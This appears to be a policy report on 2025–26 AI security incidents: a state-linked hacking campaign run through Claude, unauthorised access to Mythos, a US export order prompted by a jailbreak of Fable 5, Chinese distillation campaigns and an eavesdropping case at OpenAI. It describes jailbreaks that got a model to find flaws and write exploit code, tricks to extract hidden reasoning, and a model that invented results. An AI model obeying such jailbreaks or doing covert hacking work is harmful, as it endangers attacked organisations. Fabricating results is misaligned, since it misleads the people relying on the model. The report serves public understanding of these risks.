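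Even if the true figure is lower than 80 percent, the campaign matters for states short of skilled hackers. If a model can do most of the routine work, the same hackers can attack more targets, although GTG-1002's results suggest that many of those attempts would fail.

### The attribution to China

Anthropic expressed "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, but didn't explain why in its report. The report contains no network addresses, malicious files or other technical indicators that security companies could compare with their own records. Anthropic did notify "industry partners", who may have received more information than the public.

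The attribution is harder to check because the hackers relied overwhelmingly on free, public software, and investigators can't recognise a group by tools that anyone can download. In the Axios library attack, by contrast, the attackers' backdoor helped Google link them to a known group.

Anthropic probably had evidence that outside investigators lack, since it could examine the hackers' accounts and their instructions to Claude. The choice of targets fits espionage, and so does a sign that the hackers passed their access to other teams for longer operations. Both are consistent with hackers working for a government, but neither points to China in particular.

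China denied involvement, as an accused government normally would whether or not it was responsible. Anthropic had an interest too, since it sells Claude and it argued in its report that defenders need Claude because attackers have such capable tools. But the company also admitted that hackers had fooled its model, and it volunteered the embarrassing detail about the invented results.

If the attribution is right, the campaign falls into one of the top two grades of state link, "run by the state" or "paid or directed by the state". "State-sponsored" could mean either, and Anthropic doesn't say which government body was involved.

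Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, wrote to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, on 2 December 2025 (U.S. Senate, 2025). They asked when Anthropic had alerted the government, which agencies were investigating, and whether the group had targeted American agencies or contractors. They also asked about any similar cases and set a deadline of 9 January 2026. Anthropic's report doesn't identify the authorities it worked with or give the date it first contacted them.

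The senators' letter isn't independent support for the attribution, because its description of the campaign comes entirely from Anthropic. The senators also slightly overstated Anthropic's claim. They wrote that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of "the operation" without any human involvement, but Anthropic's figure covered only the tactical work.

### The private group that reached Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview so they could find and repair flaws in their software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. It had withheld the model from general release because of its hacking abilities. ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, reports that a private group on the chat service Discord, whose members look for information about unreleased AI models, gained access to the model on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced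 the programme.

One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had legitimate credentials. The group also guessed the model's online address from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI companies with people to help train their models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the Mercor breach to LiteLLM, an open-source tool compromised by TeamPCP, the criminal group behind several such attacks. Another group, Lapsus$, used the compromised tool to get into Mercor.

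Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that the group had access. Its members said they used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, partly to avoid detection. Fortune (2026) noted that they could still use the model when Bloomberg published its story about two weeks later. Bloomberg's source also claimed that they could access other unreleased Anthropic models.

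Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no evidence that the access went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Nothing in these accounts connects the group to a government. Its members seem to be enthusiasts, and spies would probably not have given a reporter a demonstration.

The incident is still relevant to state attacks, because a foreign service could also recruit a contractor or buy leaked data. Unlike the Discord group, however, a state that wanted Mythos for hacking would eventually have to ask it to hack something, and Anthropic is most likely to notice those requests.

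### The order against foreign users

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards against misuse. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from both, inside or outside the United States. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check customers' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone.

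The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He said officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

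Lutnick didn't have to show that any foreign service had used the models. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that he relied partly on a rule that lets his department require a licence where there is an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military intelligence users. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog finds the choice of rule odd, because the rule concerns such users from a defined set of countries, while the order applied to all foreigners, including citizens of close allies.

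Members of Congress asked the department on 18 June for the factual basis of its finding, in a letter published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

The immediate trigger was apparently a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do things its safeguards should prevent. Amazon's researchers had found they could prompt Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the problem and refused to fix it. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and minor.

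Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) backs this up with tests in which several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese developer, found the same flaws. If those tests are sound, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners didn't keep China from anything it could have gained through Amazon's technique. The argument doesn't extend to Mythos 5. Anthropic describes that model as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other, so the government had a stronger reason to worry about who was using it.

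On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence, after deciding that suitable safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and advance copies of its reports on misuse, so officials would read about a campaign like GTG-1002 before the public did.

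### Did a Chinese group use Mythos?

The day after the order, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that, according to one unnamed person, the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. He couldn't establish which group it was, how it had got in or how the White House knew.

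Two days later White House officials gave The Washington Post a more detailed account, which the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun summarised in *미 정부, 미토스 사전사용 명단서 ‘중국 연계 의혹’ 한국 통신사 확인해*. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for early access to a new version of Mythos. Anthropic then added about 50 more and took several days to name them. Officials found that one was a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. Anthropic quickly withdrew the company's access.

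WIRED identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator. SK Telecom denies the alleged link to China. Its own business there is small, with seven employees and about $1.9 million in revenue in 2024, Tom's Hardware reported. The officials seem to have been concerned about its parent, SK Group, which has large investments in China. Another SK Group company, the chipmaker SK hynix, received access in the same expansion.

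SK Telecom may well be the "China-linked group" that Albergotti's source meant. Both stories concern Mythos and describe the suspicion as a reason for the order. If they are the same case, Anthropic gave SK Telecom access as a partner and US officials then objected, so nobody broke in. There is no public evidence that SK Telecom passed anything to China. If the cases are separate, the public knows almost nothing about the one Albergotti's source described.

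Anthropic told Albergotti that the White House hadn't raised Chinese access to Mythos when they discussed the jailbreak and the export controls. That doesn't contradict the SK Telecom story, because the request to remove SK Telecom came earlier. WIRED's reporting indicates that the government wasn't threatening export controls at that point. The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* cites officials who told the Post they had been considering the controls for weeks, but they may not have told Anthropic.

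On this evidence, the order shows that the government feared foreign spies would use Anthropic's models, but it doesn't establish that any had used Mythos or Fable.

### Account misuse and breaches of the lab

GTG-1002 broke into its victims' systems, but there are no reports that it broke into Anthropic's. It used Claude as any customer does, by sending requests and receiving answers. The campaign is therefore little evidence of how well Anthropic protects its model weights, and even the strongest protection for them would not have stopped it.

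The campaign tested Anthropic's ability to recognise a hostile customer. Each task looked innocent on its own, so the company needed to notice patterns across many requests. It has since been developing ways to detect such attacks earlier. A lab can also check customers' identities more carefully, but resellers and stolen credentials make this less effective.

The Discord group's access was a more serious failure in one respect, because Anthropic had never agreed to let its members use Mythos. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* blames the practice of restricting a model through vendors' environments instead of technical controls. A lab that shares a dangerous model with 150 organisations depends on the security of all of them and of their contractors. But the group could only use the model where it was hosted, and nobody has reported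 that it copied the weights.

An intruder inside a lab's network might be able to copy its models and use them outside the lab's supervision. When someone misuses a model through an account, the lab can at least investigate afterwards and warn the victims, if it has kept the records. Anthropic now stores Fable customers' data for 30 days for this reason, and says it has lost goodwill among customers as a result.

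Repeated use can also become a kind of theft, through distillation.

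## The distillation campaigns attributed to Chinese companies

Anyone who asks an AI model enough questions can train another model on the answers, which is called distillation. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Since early 2025 American labs have accused Chinese companies of distilling their models without permission, largely through fake accounts. In September 2026 three US agencies backed the accusation, named six companies and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The public evidence against some of the companies is fairly strong, but the agencies published no evidence about the government.

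### How distillation works

Engineers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher, and the one that learns from them the student. Distilling someone else's model takes four steps:

1. Choose the prompts. The engineers write questions and tasks in the areas where they want the student to improve, such as programming. Software can turn a few templates into thousands of variations.
2. Collect the answers. They send the prompts through one or more accounts and save the replies. They especially want the teacher's reasoning, the working it produces before its final answer, because this teaches the student a method as well as a result. Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning to discourage distillation, so distillers try to trick the model into writing it out.
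3. Filter them. The engineers throw out wrong, incomplete or repetitive answers. If the teacher wrote a program, for instance, they can run it and see whether it works.
4. Train the student. The student predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time, and training adjusts its weights so that it gives the teacher's actual next token a higher probability.

Distillers can also have the teacher model grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used Claude to do this against set criteria. A developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

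A lab that distils its own model can see the probability that the teacher gave to every possible next token, which is much more informative than the one token the teacher chose. Outsiders normally get only the text.

### Distilled models and stolen weights

A stolen copy of a model's weights can do everything the original can, whereas a distilled model learns only from what appeared in the original's answers and doesn't acquire the original's architecture or the methods that produced it. The distiller also needs a reasonably good model to start from and enough chips to train it.

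Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, distilling a frontier model can help a student model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities, even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to general reasoning, which helps with almost every task. The teacher's safeguards do not transfer in the same way, so the student's developer would have to build its own.

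A company that wants to sell a competitive model may find distillation more attractive than stealing the weights. The company doesn't have to break into anything or recruit an insider, and it can release the distilled model as its own product. An intelligence service that wants the best available hacking tool would presumably prefer the weights. It could also distil from a stolen copy, using all of the model's output probabilities.

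### What the labs reported

OpenAI began complaining publicly about distillation in early 2025. In a February 2026 letter to the House Select Committee on China, it described evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil models from OpenAI and other American labs (Defense One, 2026). OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. OpenAI also said that the activity continued and changed when the company tried to stop it, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

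Google also reported attempts to extract its models' capabilities, but these came from around the world, and researchers made some of them. Chinese companies are therefore not the only ones doing this, even if they are the ones American officials talk about.

Anthropic gave the most detail. On 23 February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September it added figures for May to July 2026 and said it had disrupted further campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February.

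| Company | Disclosed | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | September 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | Over 151 million |

Anthropic said it was highly confident which company ran each campaign, and unlike in the GTG-1002 case, it gave some of its reasons. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. Data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans, and it redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. In some cases, other companies had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms. Outsiders can't check the underlying records, but evidence of this kind could identify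 a company, and several separate clues support the same conclusion.

### Why the accounts are hard to spot

The 24,000 accounts in the February disclosure averaged about 670 exchanges each, for a total of 16 million. Anthropic didn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but if each account had been active for a month, it would have averaged about 22 exchanges a day. A programmer who uses Claude at work can easily send more than that, so a limit low enough to stop these accounts would also stop many paying customers.

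Some accounts may have been much busier than the average. But the companies also bought access through proxy services that resell Claude. These services mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic closed.

As in the GTG-1002 campaign, each request looks innocent on its own. In one of Anthropic's examples, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Such a request becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send variations tens of thousands of times. Anthropic therefore looks for connections between accounts, such as shared payment methods and synchronised timing.

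Alibaba's campaign was less discreet, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges in a day from more than 3,500 accounts, by Anthropic's count. That is roughly 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, a rate that no human user would keep up, although an automated business tool might. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded requests from users of its own model, Kimi, to Claude, showed the users Claude's replies, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, which is fewer than six per account per day. Because real people wrote the requests and each account sent so few, neither their content nor their number would have looked unusual.

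### The White House memo of April 2026

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent government departments a memo, NSTM-4, on "adversarial distillation". Newsday reported that he accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale campaigns against American models. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, he said the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and jailbreaks. He named no companies.

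Some coverage made this sound like hacking. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* describes the foreign entities as "cracking into" American networks, but using proxy accounts and jailbreaks doesn't require breaking into a network. The same article reports that Kratsios conceded that distillers can't reproduce the full capabilities of the American models, but complained that they can sell something similar for less. He also said they could remove the original's safeguards.

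Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes that the memo referred to information held by the US government, so Kratsios may have relied on more than the labs' public accounts. He promised to work with American companies to identify campaigns. Trump was due to visit Beijing the following month to seek economic concessions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Kratsios may have wanted to pressure China before the talks, but Trump was also expected to try to reset relations, which would have been a reason to keep quiet.

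### The advisory of 8 September 2026

The government named companies less than five months later. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024. The agencies gave dates and named the models involved:

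| Company | Period | Teachers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Training Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | Improving its models, including at software engineering |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Improving M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT-5 family | Improving Step 4's coding and ability to carry out tasks |
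| Z.AI (Zhipu) | By mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Developing reasoning |

Some of this repeats what Anthropic had already published, including MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Other details would be hard for one lab to see in its own records. For example, the agencies say the companies test the quality of the answers they receive in order to detect countermeasures. The agencies probably had other sources for these claims, perhaps secret ones, but don't name any.

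The dates in the DeepSeek list are inconsistent. The agencies say the company used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released the first version of V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of the Claude, Gemini or Grok models on the list had come out. Only some of the GPT-4 models could have contributed to the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous. The agencies may have meant the updated versions that DeepSeek released later in 2025. Even so, GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, both after the period the agencies give. The inconsistencies may be due to careless drafting, but they make the advisory an unreliable guide to which American model helped which Chinese one.

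Moonshot's list also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download. Training on its answers doesn't require a fraudulent account, and it is unclear why the agencies treat it like the other models on the list.

#### Access and warning signs

Besides buying access from the grey-market "transfer stations", the companies sent requests directly to the labs, through cloud providers, and through services that combine many models. If a lab blocked one route, the companies' software automatically tried another. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers.

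The agencies described several techniques missing from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists them: sharing subscriptions to get around restrictions, sending all requests through a central system, automatically removing identifying data, and choosing the cheapest route for each request. These techniques suggest a permanent operation with its own engineers, but not a government in particular, because any company that sends millions of requests wants to keep costs down.

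The agencies say a lab should be suspicious if a customer's usage is out of proportion to what they pay for, if a new account immediately hits its maximum, or if an apparently individual user sends as much as a large business. Other signs are accounts with similar registration or payment details, frequent switching between models, and thousands or millions of queries on one topic. Security Affairs' *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* notes that any one sign may mean nothing, and that the agencies rely on the combination.

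#### The three recommended steps

The agencies want labs to detect such accounts, alter the answers they receive, and share information with other model providers, cloud companies and resellers.

Altering the answers is the controversial step. A lab could give a suspected distiller shallower reasoning or a different but still correct explanation, making the answers less useful for training. The agencies advise against telling the customer, who would otherwise open another account. They say labs should treat safety researchers and outside evaluators differently and tell them about any changes. But a lab has to distinguish these users from distillers, and SecureWorld notes that a large business or someone running a benchmark can look a lot like a distiller. Now that the advice is public, honest heavy users may also wonder whether they are getting worse answers than they pay for.

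OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation by April. In October Anthropic also stopped users from altering the history of a conversation and separated its models more strictly from one another, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Measures like these apply to every customer, so they don't depend on correctly identifying the distillers.

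### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

The agencies write in their summary that the six companies extracted data "likely with Chinese government awareness". In the section on attribution, they write that the Chinese AI sector adopted a distillation strategy "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". The second claim is weaker, because an official could know that companies were learning from American models without knowing about fake accounts or any particular campaign.

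The agencies give no evidence for either version. SecureWorld describes the government's awareness as an inference, not a documented finding. The agencies may have intercepted messages they can't publish, or they may have reasoned that Beijing watches its leading AI companies too closely to have missed campaigns this large. "Likely" leaves considerable room for doubt on their probability scale, and they don't give a confidence level.

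Chinese officials very likely knew about the accusations by September 2026, since OpenAI had been complaining for more than a year and a half, Anthropic had named three companies, and the White House had published its memo. The claim is new information only if officials knew before the public did or knew more than the public does. The agencies don't say when officials found out or what they knew.

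Beijing could also have known about the campaigns without directing them. To show that it did direct them, the agencies would need evidence such as an instruction to a company, money paid for the purpose, or a government body choosing which abilities to copy. The companies had ample commercial reasons to run the campaigns without being told to, since distillation saves time and money. Several Chinese developers receive state investment and subsidised computing, but the state can provide that support without ordering a company to distil Claude.

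Anthropic's September disclosure contains some evidence that Beijing did not direct the campaigns. Moonshot forwarded Kimi requests to Claude, including some from a user whom Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with China's armed forces. The user had uploaded surveillance data about one person, drawn from hundreds of cameras in the city of Chengdu, some of them outside military sites. DeepSeek similarly forwarded requests that exposed data from a Russian agency associated with the defence ministry. If Beijing had been running these campaigns, it would presumably have warned its own military not to send secrets to an American company. But governments often keep secret programmes from their own officials, and the case is weak evidence about whether someone else in the government knew.

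Even if the agencies are right about awareness, the campaigns count only as tolerated, not as state-backed.

### China's reply and the case for the defence

China rejects the broader charge that it owes its progress to stolen trade secrets, as its commerce ministry did over the sanctions in the Linwei Ding case. That denial doesn't settle the distillation dispute, because a company could have trained on Claude's answers without taking a trade secret. Answers that a lab sells to its customers are probably not secret.

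Defenders of the Chinese companies can also argue that they followed common industry practice. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", and the agencies agree that it is useful in research. Fortune (2026) covered the February accusations as part of a dispute over where industry-standard practice begins. The labs judge distillation by whether the model's owner permitted it.

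On these accounts, the distillers send requests and receive answers without breaking into the labs' systems, so their violation is a breach of contract. Critics quoted in the Taiwanese news article *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) consider breach of contract a poor basis for federal sanctions because terms of service differ between companies and can change at any time. According to the article, US law on hacking and trade secrets also appears inadequate for large-scale distillation. A company that buys saved conversations from a reseller may never have agreed to the lab's terms at all.

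Anthropic says that proxy services open accounts with false identities, stolen credit cards and access keys taken from legitimate customers. These are frauds against other people, not just breaches of contract. The proxy services, rather than the AI companies, may have committed them, and the public evidence doesn't show how much each company knew. The Taiwanese article suggests a narrower offence that requires both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's capabilities. This would cover much of what Anthropic describes without threatening ordinary research.

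Anthropic also found names, email addresses and company data in the customer conversations that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded. It thinks the two companies probably broke privacy laws and their own terms by doing so.

### How much do Chinese models owe to American ones?

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. Anthropic says, more mildly, that their advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Independent technical estimates of distillation's contribution are hard to find. A good estimate would require seeing a company's training data, or retraining its model without the distilled answers and measuring the difference.

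The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This inference is weak because the effort a company puts into collecting data doesn't measure how much the data helped. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 percent of the exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February, yet its models had changed opinions about Chinese AI more than Moonshot's or MiniMax's had.

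The agencies also say that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation, but they don't provide an alternative figure. Even at a dollar each, the 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure would have added less than 3 percent to that figure. DeepSeek may have taken far more from other labs, or the agencies may be thinking of what the American companies spent on developing the abilities it copied.

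There are better reasons to think that distillation matters. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, which it would hardly have done if the answers weren't useful. Anthropic also says its experiments produced significant gains in programming, reasoning and similar areas with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. The company has an interest in this conclusion, because it competes with these Chinese companies and supports restrictions on selling chips to China. Cheap Chinese models make both its prices and those restrictions harder to defend. Still, running its own tests is a much better method than counting requests.

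The foreword to a House Homeland Security Committee report of November 2026 says that Zhipu's newest model can build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only five months before the comparison. But Anthropic has not observed any attempt to distil Mythos Preview. If both statements are right, Zhipu didn't get this ability by copying Mythos Preview through Anthropic's service. Some of the ability may have come from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which the agencies say Zhipu distilled. Better general reasoning would help with hacking too. The rest presumably came from Zhipu's own work.

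Some critics of Chinese AI acknowledge that it involves good engineering. Just Security argues that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", which implies that engineering contributed. According to The Straits Times, a separate House China committee report in April credited DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot with concentrating on models that use little computing power. Distillation probably saved the companies considerable time and money, at least in programming and reasoning, but the public evidence doesn't show whether they would be two months or two years further behind without it.

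### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Republicans, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* in the U.S. House on 15 April. The bill is meant to stop foreign adversaries from extracting the key technical features of closed, American-owned models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it without objection a week later, the day before the White House memo.

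The bill would give the State Department, the Commerce Department and other agencies 180 days to identify the foreign entities extracting models and whoever sells them fraudulent access, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8283*. The agencies would also have to count the attacks in the previous two calendar years, which could produce the first official total. The State Department would publish a list of offenders, who could stay on it for up to five years. The Straits Times reported that the draft also pointed to sanctions through the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that restricts exports to listed companies, and through the president's emergency economic powers. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) puts the cost at $35 million up to 2031, if Congress provides the money.

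Critics worry about how a company would get on the list. The bill relies heavily on breaches of terms of service, and they fear the government could depend on what AI companies tell it instead of checking for itself. They want the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation, which seems reasonable after an advisory in which several of the models came out too late to fit the dates.

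The bill had not become law by early December 2026. On 15 November Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass it. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to add three other China measures to the annual defence bill, all about chips or chipmaking machines. She didn't mention the Model Theft Act. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. They may find some support, since the dispute isn't purely partisan. In October, a Republican and a Democrat introduced another bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define "distillation attacks" and write voluntary standards for preventing them,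 according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

The government could impose some penalties without a new law. Zhou found that, as of mid-October, it hadn't put any company on the Entity List for distillation. Zhipu was already on the list.

### The House report of November 2026

On 20 November the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese ones. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, these firms label data and sell it to Chinese developers. They are ordinary suppliers, and the data they sell is different from what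 is taken through fake accounts.

The committees used the September advisory as a source, so their report doesn't independently confirm it. They also received classified briefings and attached a classified annex, so they may have seen stronger evidence, but outsiders can't tell which conclusions depend on it.

The investigation did establish that American companies use the Chinese models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's for customer support, and Anysphere built the main model for its programming tool, Cursor, on one of Moonshot's. American businesses may therefore be paying for abilities that a Chinese company copied from an American lab, though nobody has shown how much of Alibaba's or Moonshot's models came from distillation.

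The 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and the report has a section on penalties for illicit extraction. None of the recommendations is binding. The chairmen who issued them, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, are Republicans. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and will take over the House in January. The new committee leaders will then decide whether to take up the recommendations.

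## The recording device found at OpenAI in 2026

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. A recorder there could capture executives' plans, which outsiders can't get through distillation, a way of copying some of a model's abilities. Nine days later, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors charged him with illegally intercepting conversations, not with espionage. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has tried the allegations.

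### The device and the arrest

Alfozan, 35, spent five years at Meta and joined OpenAI in July 2025. He was an engineering lead who worked on its "Agents Platform", according to his online profiles, cited in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026).

The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint. Around 28 September someone plugged the recorder into a USB port on the back of the television and hid it in toilet paper. The recorder's contents were encrypted. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans, and the company's dealings with governments and business partners. Security cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several earlier dates, although he was not authorised to enter it or attend meetings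 there.

Investigators say that from 24 September someone used the chatbot account of Alfozan's wife to ask about building such a device, and they believe it was Alfozan. 24 Chasa's *Инженерът на OpenAI, обвинен в шпионаж, поддържал контакт със саудитска кралска особа*, a Bulgarian article that relays CBS News, lists some of the questions. They covered how to start recording when someone speaks, how to listen live through a browser, and how to encrypt the memory card. Alfozan also allegedly asked a workplace tool where OpenAI's executives and outside partners met.

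On 5 October, after OpenAI had already found the recorder, cameras allegedly filmed him entering the room and looking behind the television. The same day, security staff found a similar device in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building, according to IANS's *OpenAI engineer held in US over secret recorder*. The bag also held his wallet and identification. Some later reports say he planted the first device on 5 October, which doesn't fit the Justice Department's dates.

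OpenAI told Forlini that before the arrest it had put Alfozan on leave, restricted his access and taken his work equipment. It agreed with the FBI on when to dismiss him and fired him on the day of the arrest. Forlini sees his return to the room as a continued breakdown in security. That criticism is fair if OpenAI already suspected him when he returned, unless it let him in to see what he would do. The company didn't give the date it identified him.

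OpenAI called the recorder sophisticated and designed to evade detection. But a device pictured in the FBI's release carries the brand of Seeed Studio, which sells electronics to hobbyists and developers. Someone trained by an intelligence service also wouldn't normally need a chatbot to explain how to encrypt a memory card. If he built the recorder, this suggests that he had no professional help, though a government could still have asked an amateur for information.

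### What he allegedly recorded

At first, neither OpenAI nor the FBI found evidence of a leak. OpenAI said it had no sign that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Prosecutors said in a court filing on 23 November that they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, and many of these involved "what may be trade secrets". He had allegedly sorted the files by date, renamed them by subject and used AI to transcribe some of them. He also appeared to have uploaded at least some to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of a document marked "confidential", which seemed to set out the terms of a "strategic partnership" between OpenAI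 and another company.

Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian article relaying Financial Times reporting, reports more than 160 hours of audio in total. The recorder OpenAI found can't have captured all of this in the days before its discovery, because three full days have only 72 hours. If the figures are right, Alfozan must have recorded on earlier occasions or used other devices. Prosecutors say his phone also held photographs of at least one more hidden recorder and of electronic equipment in other conference rooms. OpenAI may therefore have missed weeks of eavesdropping before its staff checked behind the television.

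Alfozan's Dropbox uploads, like Linwei Ding's uploads in the Google case, don't establish that anyone else received the material. Prosecutors haven't publicly alleged that anyone else could open Alfozan's Dropbox folder, though it would matter a great deal if someone could.

### The alleged link to Saudi Arabia

In the November filing, prosecutors wrote that while Alfozan was recording and transcribing meetings, he was "in frequent communication with various people affiliated with the Saudi government". They were alleging contact, not that the Saudis had asked for, paid for or received the recordings. The title of Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) is misleading because prosecutors used "affiliated" to describe the people Alfozan talked to, not Alfozan himself.

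The October and November filings describe several connections:

- **The royal family.** Alfozan exchanged WhatsApp messages with an unnamed Saudi royal throughout 2025 and 2026, most recently on 5 October. The royal repeatedly tried to recruit him for a Saudi AI initiative. Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal* (2026) quotes a message from May: "Saudi needs you more then [sic] the US!" Alfozan replied "100", meaning that he fully agreed, but said he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his shares vested.
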